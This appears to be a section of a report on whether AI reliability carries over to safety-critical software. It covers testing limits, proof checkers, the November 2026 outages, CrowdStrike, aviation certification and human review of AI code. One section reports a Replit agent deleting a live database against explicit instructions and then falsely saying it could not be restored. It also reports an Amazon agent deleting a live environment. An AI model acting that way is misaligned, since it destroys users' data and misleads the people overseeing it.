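METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would be so sensitive to choices like this one. Measuring it would also take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

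The 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If they do, high reliability will follow after a delay. With b = 1, the 99% horizon is about 6.6 doublings behind the 50% horizon, so at METR's estimate of 89 days per doubling, it would reach the current 50% horizon in about 19 months. The horizon at one failure in a million would take just under five years. This is a strong argument for expecting reliability to follow from general ability, but it extrapolates the trend far beyond the success rates anyone has tested.

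A 50% success rate is also an average, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could recognise the first group in advance could use GPT-5 on those tasks with more confidence than the average suggests, though it would need more evidence than METR's usual six runs per task.

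### Two hundred assumptions in one change

Small error rates add up within a single change as well as over many. Suppose a change touches 200 assumptions, and an agent respects each one with probability 0.99. The chance that all of them hold is:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Now suppose reviewers catch nine in ten of the agent's misses. Each assumption then holds with probability 0.999, and the chance that all of them hold is:

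0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

Review makes breakage much less likely here, but nearly one change in five still breaks something. Both calculations treat the assumptions as independent, so breaking one doesn't change the chance of breaking another.

Real mistakes tend to cluster. An agent might understand the system on 95 changes out of 100 and break nothing, but misunderstand it on the other five and break a fifth of the assumptions each time. It would still respect 99% of assumptions on average, but 95% of its changes would be clean, compared with 13% if its mistakes were independent. Similarly, when Ye and colleagues asked agents to write verified software, the specifications the agents failed to prove were concentrated in certain projects. A change that breaks 40 assumptions is also more likely to fail a test than one that breaks two.

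Clustering does harm when reviewers miss the same errors. If a second reviewer also catches nine in ten of the agent's misses, independently of the first, the chance that all 200 assumptions hold rises from 82% to 98%. If the second reviewer overlooks exactly what the first did, the chance doesn't change.

AI models often overlook the same things, even when different companies built them. In one of Kelly and colleagues' families of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same puzzle, while the other three puzzles caused few problems. Using another company's model as a reviewer should help, but less than the reviewer's error rate would suggest.

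One way to make software safer is to have separate teams of human programmers write the same program, then take a majority vote on the outputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

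Even without copying, two versions can fail together because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those, independently of the other, and on nothing else. Each version fails once in 1,000 inputs, and both fail together once in 10,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together only once in a million. Having two versions still helps, since each one alone fails ten times as often as both together.

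An agent can also recover from its own mistakes, which affects the arithmetic the same way a reviewer does. Rabanser and colleagues made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time, and most models coped well. But a failed tool usually returns an error or no answer, which prompts the agent to try again. A broken assumption may produce no error until the system is in use, and the study didn't measure how well agents notice such mistakes.

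### How long must a clean record be?

The finished system may be much more reliable than the agent that worked on it, but testing it can only rule out failures that are fairly common.

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of other trials. Butler and Finelli start from the chance of getting through n trials without a failure, which is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

To support a failure rate below p with 95% confidence, the record must be long enough that a system with a failure rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of matching it. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, np must be about 3, which gives a simple rule:

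n ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Testing needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials |
| 1 in a million per hour | 3 million hours, or about 340 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The last row matters because engineers use a target of about that size for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft. Running 1,000 copies at once would shorten the test to about 340 years, but Butler and Finelli thought such computers would usually be too expensive to run more than ten.

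The waits are long because some faults rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault hardly matters, but a system with thousands of them could fail every few years.

Repairs also weaken a record of running without failures, because fixing one fault may introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that testing can rule this out only with another long period without failures. The same applies to any other change, so if agents let a firm change its software twice as often, each version has half as much time to build up a record.

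Starting from other statistical assumptions doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer with no prior opinion about a system. After watching it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion.

A good record on other projects also gives only modest support. If a method has succeeded on all n of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an agent that has completed ten projects without a fault, that is 11/12, or about 92%. This estimate applies only if the next project resembles the earlier ones.

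Extremely reliable software is still possible. The telephone switches of the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But establishing that record required using many switches for years.

Faster computers now let engineers simulate far more hours of operation, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looked back on their earlier argument. They said they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. But as simulated hours increase, the main doubts become whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is right. Agents can write simulations with little effort, but an agent that misunderstands a system may build the same misunderstanding into both the software and its test.

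Systems that act rarely are also easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing to reveal a failure at the target rate for aircraft. A flight computer receiving ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. They warned, however, that slow systems usually take longer to test than this.

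### Why failed proofs do no harm

A sound checker, one that never accepts a wrong result, avoids this arithmetic for the property it checks. Suppose an AI model has only a 1% chance of producing a valid proof on each independent attempt. After 500 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The proof kernel rejects the failed attempts, so the accepted proof is just as valid as one from a model that succeeds every time.

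The result is very different when the checker makes mistakes. Let s be the chance that an attempt is right, and f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the checker accepts every right attempt, the share of accepted results that are wrong is:

(1 − s)f / (s + (1 − s)f)

Suppose the checker accepts one in every 100 wrong attempts. If half of the attempts are right, about 1% of the accepted results will be wrong. If only 1% of the attempts are right, about half of the accepted results will be wrong. A sound checker accepts no wrong attempts, so none of the accepted results will be wrong in either case. Developers who filter results with ordinary tests therefore still need an agent that is usually right, while those who use a proof kernel can manage with one that usually fails.

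The exemption covers only what the theorem states. If a proof covers 180 of the 200 assumptions in the earlier example, the agent can still break any of the other 20, and the chance that it breaks none of them is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Leaving out a tenth of the assumptions is as harmful as a review that misses a tenth of the mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but wrote that "the set of these problems is now empty". With the verified kernels seL4 and xv6, the set may no longer be empty, at least for the properties their theorems cover.

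Even then, a proof doesn't directly provide a failure rate. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini described it as evidence that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in the way the proof rules out. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a proof and all its assumptions are right, and think that the program would otherwise fail about once in 1,000 hours. From their point of view, the chance of a failure in the next hour is:

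0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

That is 10,000 times the aircraft target, and almost all the risk comes from the 1% doubt about the proof and its assumptions. To reduce that doubt, engineers would want to know how often proved properties turn out to be false in practice. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting this information.

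## What incidents in production systems show

No test can run for long enough to reveal very rare failures, so engineers also learn from failures that happen in use. In November 2026 the United States had several large failures within a week. Officials and executives blamed AI for some of them, because AI models had found thousands of flaws in existing software and organisations were hurrying to patch them before attackers could exploit them. Some of the patches reportedly broke the systems they were meant to protect.

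If this explanation is right, AI's success at a compact, checkable task contributed to failures in large, correctness-critical systems. The evidence is good for one of the outages, mixed for the banks and poor for the rest.

### The outages of November 2026

On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's email service failed for nearly a day. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. The next day, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) network disrupted radar data and communications with aircraft, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. According to *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (Inquisitr, 2026), the FAA stopped flights for over four hours, the longest nationwide stop since the September 2001 attacks.

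On Monday, thousands of people had trouble reaching accounts at JPMorgan Chase and other banks. On Tuesday, the internal network that National Security Agency staff use for classified messages began having problems, which lasted three days. United Airlines and Apple had problems around the same time, though United's lasted only 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights.

| Outage | Explanation given | Tie to security patching |
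|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | Microsoft: a hidden defect in a July update | Weak: an update was at fault, but it was months old and failed under heavy load |
| FAA, 13 November | FAA administrator: bad installation of a router on a faulty fibre-optic line | None: this was an equipment upgrade |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Chase: an isolated software bug | Disputed: a senator's office blamed patches |
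| Other banks, same week | Bank of America's chief executive: security patching prompted by AI | Moderate: an executive gave the cause, but without a detailed public account |
| NSA, from 17 November | Director of National Intelligence: patched systems did not restart | Firm, though the role of AI is unclear |
| United Airlines and Apple | Both companies: technical issues | Unknown |

The NSA case is the clearest. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as saying in a television interview that some systems had failed to "come back up" after patching. The patches were for PHP, a widely used programming language, and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled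 routine maintenance", which is vaguer but compatible with that explanation. However, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that nobody outside knew whether AI or a person had found the PHP flaw.

The banks' explanations are harder to reconcile. Chase blamed an isolated bug and said other banks had slowed only on transactions with Chase (Veiga, 2026, *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*). But Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks that had outages that week. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the banking outages and the NSA's. A week later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent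 banking tech outages*).

Both explanations could be true, because a patch can introduce a bug. But Chase said its problem was related only to the bug, and Moynihan runs a different bank. Warner's office was also relaying information from others. Without a technical report from Chase, its outage is poor evidence for either explanation.

Clayton also suggested that the wider run of outages, beyond the NSA case, happened because companies were patching on a much larger scale than before. The detailed explanations from Microsoft and the FAA don't fit this well. They deserve more weight than Clayton's general remark in an interview, even though both organisations have an interest in how the public sees their failures.

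The outages might also have clustered by chance. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes John Herrman of *New York* magazine, who thought the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". If prominent outages happen at random about once a week, there is a 63% chance that at least one week in a year will have four or more. If they happen once a fortnight, the chance is only about 9%. The likelihood of such a cluster therefore depends on how often prominent outages normally happen and on what counts as prominent. A 30-minute problem at United might have attracted little attention in a quieter week.

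### Finding a flaw and knowing what depends on it

The mechanism behind the patching explanation is plausible whatever happened at Chase. Finding a flaw is often a local task with a clear way to check the result, but working out what else relies on the flawed code can require looking at the whole system.

In a hypothetical example, a software library copies a customer's payment reference into a 32-character space without checking its length. An attacker could send 500 characters and overwrite other parts of memory. An AI model can find this flaw by reading one function, and prove it by sending a long reference and watching the program crash. The obvious patch rejects any reference longer than 32 characters, and repeating the attack shows that the patch works. Neither check requires knowing who uses the library.

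Suppose a bank's overnight payment program sends references of 36 characters. For years, the last four have landed in memory that nothing else uses, so nobody has noticed. After the patch, the library rejects every reference and the payments stop. The payment program relied on a scattered assumption that the library would accept 36 characters. The library's tests still pass because they don't include the bank's program.

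Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, described the problem much as Forlini did. He said an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds but "may not know what else breaks when you fix it". The person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Shah doesn't work for any of the organisations that had outages, so this is an informed guess about how patches fail, and he sells AI software.

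A more capable model could do better in the invented example if it could search the bank's code, because it could list the programs that call the library and test the patch with each one. But the bank's suppliers may also call the library from programs the bank can't see, and more skill at reading code won't reveal what those programs send. The patching explanation therefore doesn't show that AI is bad at tracing dependencies. Organisations may have used it more for finding flaws than for checking what their repairs would break.

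Rushing patches makes the problem worse. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that security teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit known flaws. If a firm installs three times as many patches and shorter testing doubles the share that go wrong, it will have six times as many failures.

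Delaying a patch may be worse than rushing it, though. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse. An organisation that patches quickly may therefore have more outages but fewer break-ins, and only the outages are easy to see. Steinhauer expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems.

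### Microsoft's dormant defect and the FAA's faulty line

Microsoft has published more technical detail about its outage than is available for the others. The trouble began with a July update to the gateway servers that direct traffic to its email service. The update passed load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without problems, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*.

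The defect involved a lock, which makes parts of a program take turns when they use the same data. If too many parts need the lock at once, they spend their time waiting. This gets worse on processors with more cores, because more parts of the program can run at the same time. Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores, so they missed the defect.

In its final report, Microsoft (2026) names three conditions that exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the email gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. The company considers this combination normal and says the servers would have handled the load without the defect.

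The safety mechanism then spread the failure. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to healthy servers, which then had more work and hit the same defect. The outage peaked within two hours, with more than 80% of the servers unresponsive. If total traffic had stayed the same, each remaining server would have faced about five times its usual load. When servers restarted, a backlog of traffic overwhelmed them again.

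Microsoft normally uses automatic tools to reverse a bad change, but they couldn't quickly undo one made months earlier, so engineers had to write an update that restored the old behaviour.

Microsoft wrongly assumed that testing the update on machines with fewer cores would show how it behaved on all its servers. It knew enough about its load tests and its servers to question that assumption. A more capable model with access to the same information might well have noticed the mismatch, and could have suggested a test on the larger machines. But it would still have needed a reason to look, since the update had already passed the load tests.

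The FAA's failure would have been harder to find by reading code. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, told Congress that the new router "couldn't configure itself properly" because of a fault in the primary fibre-optic line, and that this flooded the network. He called this the preliminary root cause. The installation depended on a working line, and somebody would have had to inspect the line or read a record of its fault to discover the problem. Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026) reports that Bedford was surprised that one device at a remote site could have such an effect.

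### When an agent deletes the wrong thing

The public explanations of the November outages don't establish that AI wrote or installed any of the changes. In two earlier incidents, AI agents acted on live systems themselves, and someone directly involved in each published an account.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, posted updates as he built an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

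Lemkin assumed that telling the agent to stop would stop it. The agent could read the instruction in their conversation, so this incident is very different from one in which the crucial fact is missing. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason influenced the action.

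A more capable model would probably follow such an instruction more often, but that is not enough to protect a live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent that has access only to a development copy can't delete the live data, however badly it misinterprets its instructions. Replit also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

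The second incident affected Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which led to a 13-hour interruption.

Amazon publicly disputed this account. It said the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only one service, which customers use to review their spending, in one region, and Amazon said it had received no customer enquiries about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second incident affecting AWS.

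The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the cause. Deleting and recreating an environment is an ordinary way to fix a test system but dangerous on a live one. The engineers seem to have assumed that the permissions would prevent such a step, but the settings in AWS's access controls allowed it. A capable agent could have checked those settings and asked whether customers depended on the system. It is unclear whether a better model would have done so, because neither side published a full record of the agent's actions. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, which also guards against human mistakes.

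In both incidents, the agent may have used poor judgement, but it could do damage only because somebody had given it the power to. Neither incident required the agent to uncover an obscure technical fact. The incidents are therefore better evidence about how people should deploy agents than about what agents can understand.

### CrowdStrike: 21 inputs and 20 values

People can cause much larger failures without AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike's published analysis traced the crash to a mismatch between the number of inputs the update expected and the number the software supplied.

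CrowdStrike's software watches a computer for signs of an attack. It runs inside the Windows kernel, so a serious error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends it new detection rules as data files, without changing the program. Earlier that year, CrowdStrike had introduced a type of rule with 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values.

This did no harm for months because every rule of the new type had a wildcard ("match anything") in the 21st field, so the program never needed a 21st value. One of the rules sent out on 19 July had a specific condition in that field. The program looked for the missing value, read past the end of its list and crashed.

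CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule, but the tests also used a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program checked each new rule, and it approved this one because it too expected 21 inputs. CrowdStrike didn't run the new rule in the actual software before release, partly because earlier rules of the same type had worked. It also didn't send the rule to a small group of customers first. It withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

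The failed assumption was that the program supplied as many values as the rules could use. As with the Ariane 5 guidance software, the fault had gone unnoticed because the software had worked under easier conditions. But here both numbers were in CrowdStrike's own code, so comparing them required no knowledge of the outside world. A good human reviewer or a capable model could have found the mismatch, the model probably in far less time. Formal verification would also have exposed it if the theorem had required every read to stay within the list of values. After the crash, CrowdStrike added an automatic comparison of the two numbers, a check that prevents reads past the end of the list, and gradual releases.

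This case is encouraging for people who expect general ability to carry over to large systems, because some of the most damaging scattered assumptions are in places an agent can search, and a human organisation failed to connect them. It is less encouraging about using tests to approve an agent's work, because CrowdStrike's checks failed to account for the same problem as the program they were checking.

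### What incident reports leave out

Incidents can show how a system failed, but not whether agents are more or less reliable than people, because that comparison also requires knowing how many changes each made without causing trouble.

Comparing the safety of AI-written and human-written changes requires outage rates, not just outage counts. Suppose AI-written changes cause ten serious outages in a year and human-written ones cause five. If there were a million AI-written changes and 100,000 human-written ones, the rates would be 1 in 100,000 for AI and 1 in 20,000 for people, so AI would cause one-fifth as many outages per change. Even this comparison would be unfair if people had done the most dangerous work.

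Public reports are also a selective sample. An outage that grounds aircraft is impossible to hide, but a company may say nothing about a fault it found before customers noticed. A failure that involves AI attracts more interest than one caused by a mistyped setting, which could make AI look worse, but a company that sells AI tools has a reason to describe a failure as user error. Nobody reports the outages that an agent's review prevented. Some faults also take time to appear. The Microsoft fault took more than three months to cause an outage, so changes that agents made in late 2026 may not yet have had time to fail.

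Even a complete account may not separate the model's errors from other causes. In the AWS incident, narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and a more cautious agent or a second reviewer might have prevented it too. Any one of these could have been enough, so it makes little sense to divide the blame by percentage between the model and the engineers. With the rushed patches, a well-tested change by the same author might have caused no outage.

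A useful comparison of changes written by people and by AI agents would need a record of every change, successful or not, to a group of live systems. The record would include who wrote each change (a person, an agent or both), what access the author had, what the change could affect, how much testing it received and who approved it. Investigators would follow the changes for at least a year and trace failures to their origins without knowing who had written the code. They would have to include near misses and faults that developers repaired with a later change.

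Randomly assigning comparable changes to agents and people, with the same permissions and deadlines, would be better still. The organisation could then tell whether agents caused more failures or had received different work. For critical systems, it could run this comparison on a realistic copy first, though a copy would leave out some of the conditions that cause real outages.

Suppose one in 10,000 human-written changes causes a serious incident, and AI-written changes cause them twice as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 230,000 changes of each kind. They would expect about 23 incidents from the human-written changes and 46 from the AI-written ones. A large technology company may make that many changes in a year, but the maintainers of a single safety-critical system probably won't.

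## What this means for safety-critical deployment

Without enough incidents to learn from, the maintainers of a critical system have to use other evidence to decide what to let AI do. The evidence they need depends on how they use the AI.

Engineers can examine an AI agent's edits to flight software before take-off, so they don't have to trust the agent. But when a neural network finds the runway in a camera image during landing, nobody has time to check the output. An international technical report on AI and functional safety (ISO/IEC, 2024) similarly distinguishes AI used to develop a safety function from AI used inside one.

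### Tools that engineers check and tools they trust

The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable way to meet the airworthiness rules, though not the only one. Software gets a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where a failure would not affect safety. For every level except E, developers must meet a list of objectives and produce evidence for each.

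A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which means showing that developers can rely on a tool for a particular job on a particular system. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a tool needs no qualification if engineers verify its output independently. Most aerospace projects use an unqualified compiler, for example, because engineers test the compiled program.

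Engineers have to qualify a tool if they rely on its output without verifying it. A program that turns diagrams into source code for level A software has to meet 76 objectives if nobody compares the code with the diagrams. Most tools only look for errors and can't introduce any into the aircraft. These tools have to meet 14 objectives, and nobody has to show how they were built.

An AI coding agent can introduce errors, so a company would have to either verify all the code the agent writes or qualify the agent. Qualification looks unworkable for today's models. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the four higher qualification levels also require qualifying the tools used to build a tool if nobody verifies those tools' output. For a language model, that would presumably include the software that trained it, and the company would have to repeat much of the work for each new model.

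Verifying the code is more practical, and EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, applies the same principle to AI tools in a paper for Asia-Pacific authorities. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* explains that people don't have to do all the verification, which can combine reviews, analyses and checks by other tools. A company can therefore leave the agent unqualified and qualify a much smaller checker, which would serve the same role as Lean's proof kernel.

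The standards for cars and industrial equipment use different categories but also take account of checks on a tool's output:

| Standard | How engineers classify a tool | Effect of checking its output |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 (aircraft) | Could it introduce an error or miss one, and how critical is the software? | Full independent verification removes the need for qualification |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Could its error violate a safety requirement, and how likely is somebody to catch it? | A high chance of catching errors removes the need for qualification |
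| IEC 61508 (industrial equipment) | Can its output end up in the running program, or does it only help with testing? | The class stays the same, but checks count as a way to control the tool's errors |

Under all three, the evidence is mainly about the product and how its developers made and checked it. DO-178C requires developers to trace code to requirements and test it against them. ISO 26262 also requires evidence for individual software components, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out. Even if an agent proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would not help its code meet any of these requirements.

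ISO 26262 lets a tool's record count towards its qualification in some cases, but only if the tool has done the same job under comparable conditions. An agent's record on theorems would not count, and even its record on car software would count for less each time its developer replaced the model.

The standards share a weakness with formal verification, since code can meet every requirement even when one of them is wrong. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that must reject engine speeds outside 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute. A developer can trace the 6,000 limit in the code to a written requirement. If the manufacturer later fits an engine that runs safely at 6,500, the limit will be wrong even though it still matches the requirement.

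### When AI writes faster than people can review

The rule about unqualified tools works only if somebody really verifies the output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also reports on code review at the firm that set out to double its output with AI. The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

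| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The median reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but approved roughly twice as many without comment, and the share of changes that were reverted did not rise. The firm sold business software and was free to review less. A company following DO-178C could not release code it had not verified, so its reviewers' capacity would limit how much AI-written code it could use.

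That limit is inconvenient, but it means the rule is working. The danger is that a company will keep recording approvals but review the changes less thoroughly. An audit could miss this, because it is easy to confirm that someone approved a change and hard to confirm how carefully they read it.

Trusting an AI can also lead people to check its work less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which a reviewer was told that the drafter made errors 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When told the true rate, the reviewer looked something up every time and no wrong figure reached the client. A famous proof by an AI could have the same effect on people reviewing AI-written flight software, if it leads them to expect fewer mistakes than the AI makes.

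*Counting the Bandages* applies the earlier rule for rare failures to deciding when to stop reviewing a kind of task. A team that can accept one serious error in 10,000 changes would have to audit about 30,000 changes and find no serious errors before it stopped reviewing them.

A company might instead let an AI reviewer replace the human one. Under DO-330, it would then have to qualify the AI reviewer, because it would be relying on the reviewer's output. A tool that only looks for errors may need to meet just 14 objectives, but DO-330 dates from 2011 and was written for conventional tools. Engineers can state exactly which violations a conventional tool must detect and then test it, but nobody knows how to write a complete list of the mistakes that an AI reviewer of flight software must find.

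Zinovyeva and colleagues built a coding assistant for the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO that keeps people in control, with separate tools to generate, edit and verify code. The researchers thought the model that wrote the code was badly placed to decide whether it needed checking, so they let developers run the verification tool on any code. In a two-week pilot, nine developers used the verification tool more than any other.

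The AI's C code had fewer violations than production code by AUMOVIO's engineers, but the checks were simple pattern matches, and the researchers attributed the result to what the checks counted rather than to better code. They had left out any rule that required following data through the program or between functions, which is where scattered assumptions are likely to be. They say production use also requires established checking tools.

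Machine-checked proof offers the best chance of keeping up with AI, because a proof checker isn't affected by fatigue or growing trust in the author, as human reviewers can be. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that barely reviewed AI code has no path to certification under these standards, and proposes a loop in which formal verification guides the model. People can then spend their time on the specification and the environment. But the proof has to cover the properties that matter. In the Ada/SPARK project, the agents proved that their SSH code had no run-time errors even though it was generating the wrong keys.

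### AI that makes decisions while the system runs

Engineers can't trace each of a neural network's millions of numbers to a requirement, as they can with a line of code. According to EASA's paper, such a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. The developer therefore has to show that the data represent the conditions of use, that the model performs well enough across a declared operational domain, and that somebody will notice if its performance falls.

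For the runway camera, the domain might be dry runways in daylight with visibility above 5 km. The developer would test the model throughout that domain and give the aircraft a way to detect when conditions fall outside it. The Ariane 5 team declared no such domain for its reference unit.

European aviation rules for AI that assists people or works with them are still in draft. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and describes it as a response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the first proposal's general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

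In June 2026, EASA also released a third version of its guidance, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) found no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

The technical standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly preparing ARP6983/ED-324 for systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026 for the standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with an analysis of reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

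AI development tools may get their own rules. The draft of another standard, ISO/IEC 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying these tools, according to workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

### What 80% and 96% leave open

Two results from late 2026 show how much a developer would still have to establish after a system scores very well. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which they could ask questions and order tests. The AI was right on 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

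That is strong evidence that the system can find a diagnosis from the facts of a case. A hospital would also need to know what happens to the patients the system misdiagnoses. Suppose the system diagnoses 800 of 1,000 patients correctly and wrongly sends home 20 who need urgent treatment. A doctor diagnoses 470 of the same patients correctly but sends home only 10 who need urgent treatment, because the doctor keeps patients in for observation when unsure. The system would be much more accurate but make twice as many of the most dangerous mistakes. A hospital can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether a real system would make more or fewer of these mistakes than its doctors.

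Real patients also forget which medicines they take, and laboratories mix up samples. A simulated case tests the system against such problems only if its designers included them. The best next step would be a trial that randomly assigned real patients to doctors with and without the system and tracked their outcomes. In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on the risks of machine learning in medical devices, but it excludes devices that use large language models, so it doesn't cover Microsoft's system.

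The other result comes from a proof of concept described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, a robot that handled 500 parts in a shift would fail on about 20. A worker could pick up any parts it left in the bin, but even one failure could be serious if the robot packed the wrong brake part or hit somebody with its arm.

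A factory can guard against some of those failures without a better model by using a conventional safety controller to stop the robot whenever a person comes near, regardless of the AI's commands. ISO/IEC's report also covers using ordinary safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The controller is simple enough to verify thoroughly, so the robot's 4% failure rate matters much less for the workers' safety.

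This protection requires a safe state to fall back on. A two-legged humanoid robot may fall if it loses power, so even stopping it takes care. An aircraft on final approach can't stop at all, and a hospital can't make a patient safe by switching off the diagnostic system.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. AI played no part, and the software central to both crashes, MCAS, worked as Boeing had designed it. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, which was meant to make the aircraft handle like older 737s when its nose was high. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

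MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. In its final report on the first crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) listed this as a contributing factor. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor by about 21 degrees, and nobody caught the error before the flight. The alert meant to warn the crew when the two sensors disagreed was not working because Boeing had not enabled it correctly.

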